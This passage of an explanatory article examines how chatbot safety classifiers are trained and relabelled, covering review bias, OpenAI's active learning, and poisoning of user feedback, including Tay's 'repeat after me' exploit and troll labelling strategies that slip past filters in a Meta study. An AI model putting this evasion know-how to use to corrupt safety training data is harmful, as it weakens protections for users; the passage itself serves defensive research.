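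When the model passed a message labeled harmful in the test, the label was wrong 77% of the time. But when the model flagged a message labeled safe, the model was nearly always wrong. A developer could therefore have improved the labels by using the model only to change them from "harmful" to "safe". However, the people who judged whether the label or the model was wrong had also built the model.

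The same rule might fail for another classifier. Zaratiana and colleagues inspected some of GLiGuard's errors and found that a notable portion of its apparent false alarms were on messages that arguably deserved a flag. Before letting a model overwrite labels, a developer would need people to check a sample of the messages it flagged that were labeled safe, and a sample of those it passed that were labeled harmful.

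### Reviewing only what the classifier flags

If people read only the messages a classifier flags, it can keep missing the same kinds of abuse even when they check every new label. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 messages of each of two kinds of abuse, and the classifier catches 80% of the first kind and 10% of the second.

| | First kind | Second kind |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 1,000 | 1,000 |
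| Flagged and reviewed | 800 | 100 |
| Passed and never reviewed | 200 | 900 |
| Share of the abuse in the new data | 89% | 11% |

All 900 new labels may be correct, but the second kind makes up 11% of the abuse in the new data instead of 50%. The next classifier gets eight times as many examples of the kind its predecessor already caught well as of the second kind. The result is even worse if the developer treats all unflagged messages as safe, because 900 examples of the second kind are then mislabeled.

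Training on corrections from this kind of review can also make the classifier more lenient over time, because reviewers correct false alarms but never misses.

Reviewers can find messages of the second kind by reading a random sample of unflagged messages. Suppose the classifier flags 2,000 of 100,000 messages. Of those 2,000, 900 are abuse and 1,100 are harmless. If reviewers also read a random 5,000 of the 98,000 unflagged messages, they will find, on average, about 10 of the first kind and 46 of the second.

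These 56 messages hardly change the training data, because the second kind rises only from 11% to 15% of the abuse. They are mainly useful for estimating how much the classifier misses. Each message in the sample represents 19.6 unflagged ones (98,000 / 5,000), so the 46 examples of the second kind imply about 900 misses and the 10 of the first kind imply about 200. The developer learns that the two kinds are about equally common and that the classifier's overall recall is only 45%, neither of which could be learned from the flagged messages alone.

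The developer could also give each sampled message 19.6 times the usual weight in training, which would restore the balance between the two kinds. But the next classifier would then depend heavily on 46 examples, and a single labelling mistake would count almost 20 times as much. Looking for more messages like those 46 would usually be safer.

Reviewers read about 89 messages in the unflagged sample for each unsafe one they find, compared with just over two in the flagged set. This extra work makes it tempting to review only flagged messages.

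### How OpenAI chose messages to label

Active learning is a way to spend a limited labelling budget on the messages likely to improve a classifier most. Markov and colleagues describe the method OpenAI used in 2022, which mixed random messages with ones the classifier had picked out:

1. Software draws a large random sample of messages from OpenAI's traffic and masks personal information. The current classifier scores each message for every category of harm.
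2. Three selection methods run in parallel. One picks messages at random, one picks from those with a score above a threshold, and one picks those with a score closest to 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.
3. Software combines the selections and adjusts them so that large groups of similar messages don't crowd out small ones. It weights groups by the square root of their size. If one source supplied 10,000 candidates and another supplied 100, the first would get 10 times the weight of the second instead of 100 times.
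4. People label the chosen messages, and OpenAI trains a new classifier that scores the next sample.

The high-scoring messages provide likely examples of abuse and reveal false alarms. The uncertain ones help refine the classifier's decision boundary, and the random ones keep part of the data representative of real traffic. OpenAI changed the mix over time, depending on which categories most needed improvement.

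To test the method, the researchers started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds. In each round, the classifier scored 500,000 messages from OpenAI's traffic, and about 2,000 of them were labelled and added to the training data. The researchers also trained a second series of classifiers, adding the same number of messages but choosing them all at random. The table shows how often the chosen messages were unsafe.

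| Category | Random choice | Active learning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 times |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 times |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 times |
| Hateful content with threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 times |

About 40% of the messages chosen by active learning were unsafe in some way, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. The gain for hateful threats was 22-fold, or about 40 examples instead of two across all three rounds. The extra examples are very useful because a classifier can learn almost nothing about a category from two.

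Classifiers trained on the actively chosen messages also improved more in every category. Markov and colleagues reported up to a tenfold gain in performance over random choice for rare categories. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which can't exceed 1, so a tenfold gain means the score with random choice was at most 0.1. The new classifier could still be weak in such a category, since a rise from 0.03 to 0.3 is also tenfold.

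### What active learning still misses

Two of OpenAI's three selection methods use the classifier's own scores, one to pick high-scoring messages and the other to pick uncertain ones. If the classifier scores some kind of abuse near 0, neither method picks those messages, and they can enter the training data only through the third method, random selection. Suppose this abuse makes up 0.03% of traffic, as hateful threats did in the random sample, and a third of each round's 2,000 messages are random. Reviewers would then find about one example every five rounds.

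The labels have a similar gap. OpenAI's regular audits covered only messages that an annotator or the classifier had considered undesired, so they couldn't find unsafe messages that both had missed.

Only about 5% of the training examples were in languages other than English, and OpenAI had not yet tested the classifier rigorously on those languages. The researchers also lacked the computing resources to try diversity sampling, which groups similar messages and picks some from each group. This method could have helped find abuse that the classifier scores near 0, because it can select messages that differ from the rest of the training data regardless of their scores.

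Newer active learning uses clustering. In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Krause and Chang (2025) report that a method from Google Ads for detecting advertisements that break its policies reduces training data by orders of magnitude. According to a summary by the blogger joejoe1313 (2025), a language model first labels a large pool of examples, and clustering then finds where its positive and negative labels overlap. Experts label only those confusing cases, and Google retrains the model on them. Google repeats this cycle while tracking how well the model agrees with the experts.

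This saves experts a lot of time, but the first model's labels still determine which examples they check. If the model labels every example of some violation as harmless, there may be no overlap, and then no expert will check those examples. The results also come from advertising, where messages look quite different from chatbot conversations.

Developers need some unsafe messages that their classifier didn't help to select. In adversarial collection rounds, people deliberately look for new classifier errors. A separate detector, such as Anthropic's self-assessment, can also find misuse that other methods overlooked. Both sources miss some unsafe messages too, but they are less likely to miss exactly the same ones as the classifier.

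### Reports from users who may lie

Users also read messages the classifier allowed, so their reports and ratings can reveal what it missed. But anyone can submit a false report, and some users will try to make the system learn the wrong labels.

The best-known warning is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations with the public. CNN (2016) reported that it was posting praise of Hitler and hatred of feminists less than a day after its launch. Some users found that Tay would repeat anything after the words "repeat after me", and others tricked it into agreeing with hateful statements. Microsoft called this a coordinated attack. Repeating a sentence on command requires no learning, so Tay's posts are poor evidence of how quickly false feedback can corrupt a model.

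*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) measured that effect in a controlled test at Meta. The researchers took messages with reliable labels from Dinan and colleagues' 2019 collection and assigned about ten to each simulated user. Half the users were "helpers", who always labelled messages correctly, and half were "trolls". The researchers trained small classifiers on 200 of these messages and tested them on 1,000 messages with correct labels.

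They tried several ways to filter out false labels. Each first splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one, and uses it to predict the labels in the remaining part. The simplest filter removes every message whose predicted label differs from the user's label. Another removes all of a user's messages if too many of their labels differ from the predictions, and a third does both.

A softer filter calculates a trust score for each message:

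trust = α × f + (1 − α) × g

Here f is the probability that the model gives to the user's label, g is the average of f over the same user's other messages, and α sets how much each counts. Suppose α is 0.5 and f is 0.7. If g is 0.9, the trust score is 0.8. If g is 0.2, the score is 0.45, and a filter with a cut-off of 0.5 would remove the message.

When all the users were helpers, the classifier's error rate was 4%. The table shows the results when half of the users were trolls of three different kinds.

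| Filter | Trolls who reverse most labels | Trolls who call everything safe | Trolls who send only subtle abuse and call it safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious messages | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| Remove both | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Trust score | 15% | 17% | 30% |
| Remove all troll data (needs perfect knowledge) | 8% | 6% | 5% |

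Removing both suspicious users and suspicious messages worked best against the first two kinds of troll. A single odd label could be an honest mistake, but a troll submits many odd labels. The error rates aren't good estimates for a real service, because Ju and colleagues kept the training sets very small to make the task difficult.

None of the filters improved on ordinary training for the trolls in the last column, and these four made the classifier worse. The trolls' subtle abuse was always labelled safe, and the data contained no similar messages with the correct label, so a model trained on it is likely to label such abuse safe too. The same weakness affects any method that uses one part of a dataset to check another, including the ones OpenAI and the Qwen team used. These methods can only find labels that conflict with the rest of the data, so they miss mistakes that are consistent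 throughout it.

Even without trolls, a developer can create the same problem by treating every unreported message as safe. If users report obvious insults but not subtle abuse, every example of subtle abuse will get the wrong label. Ju and colleagues faced a similar problem when they tested their methods on real conversations with Meta's BlenderBot 3. Users hadn't labelled their own messages, so the researchers treated them all as if users had marked them safe.

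For this test, crowdworkers judged 527 messages from 81 conversations. The researchers scored the messages with Dinan and colleagues' 2019 safety classifier. They identified trolls better when they included the user's other messages than when they scored each message alone. But this method relies on the old classifier to determine which users to trust, so a troll whose abuse it consistently misses will look like a helper.

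Filtering out suspected trolls can also remove honest users. When all the users were helpers, the filter raised the error rate from 4% to 6% because it discarded correct labels. On a real service, the people it removes might share a point of view. For example, members of a minority group may repeatedly report abuse that the classifier and most other users don't recognise. A filter based on disagreement could reject all their reports, including those that would most improve the next classifier.

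Ju and colleagues tested only one cycle of training. They leave open whether errors would build up or correct themselves if each new classifier learned from its own users' feedback.
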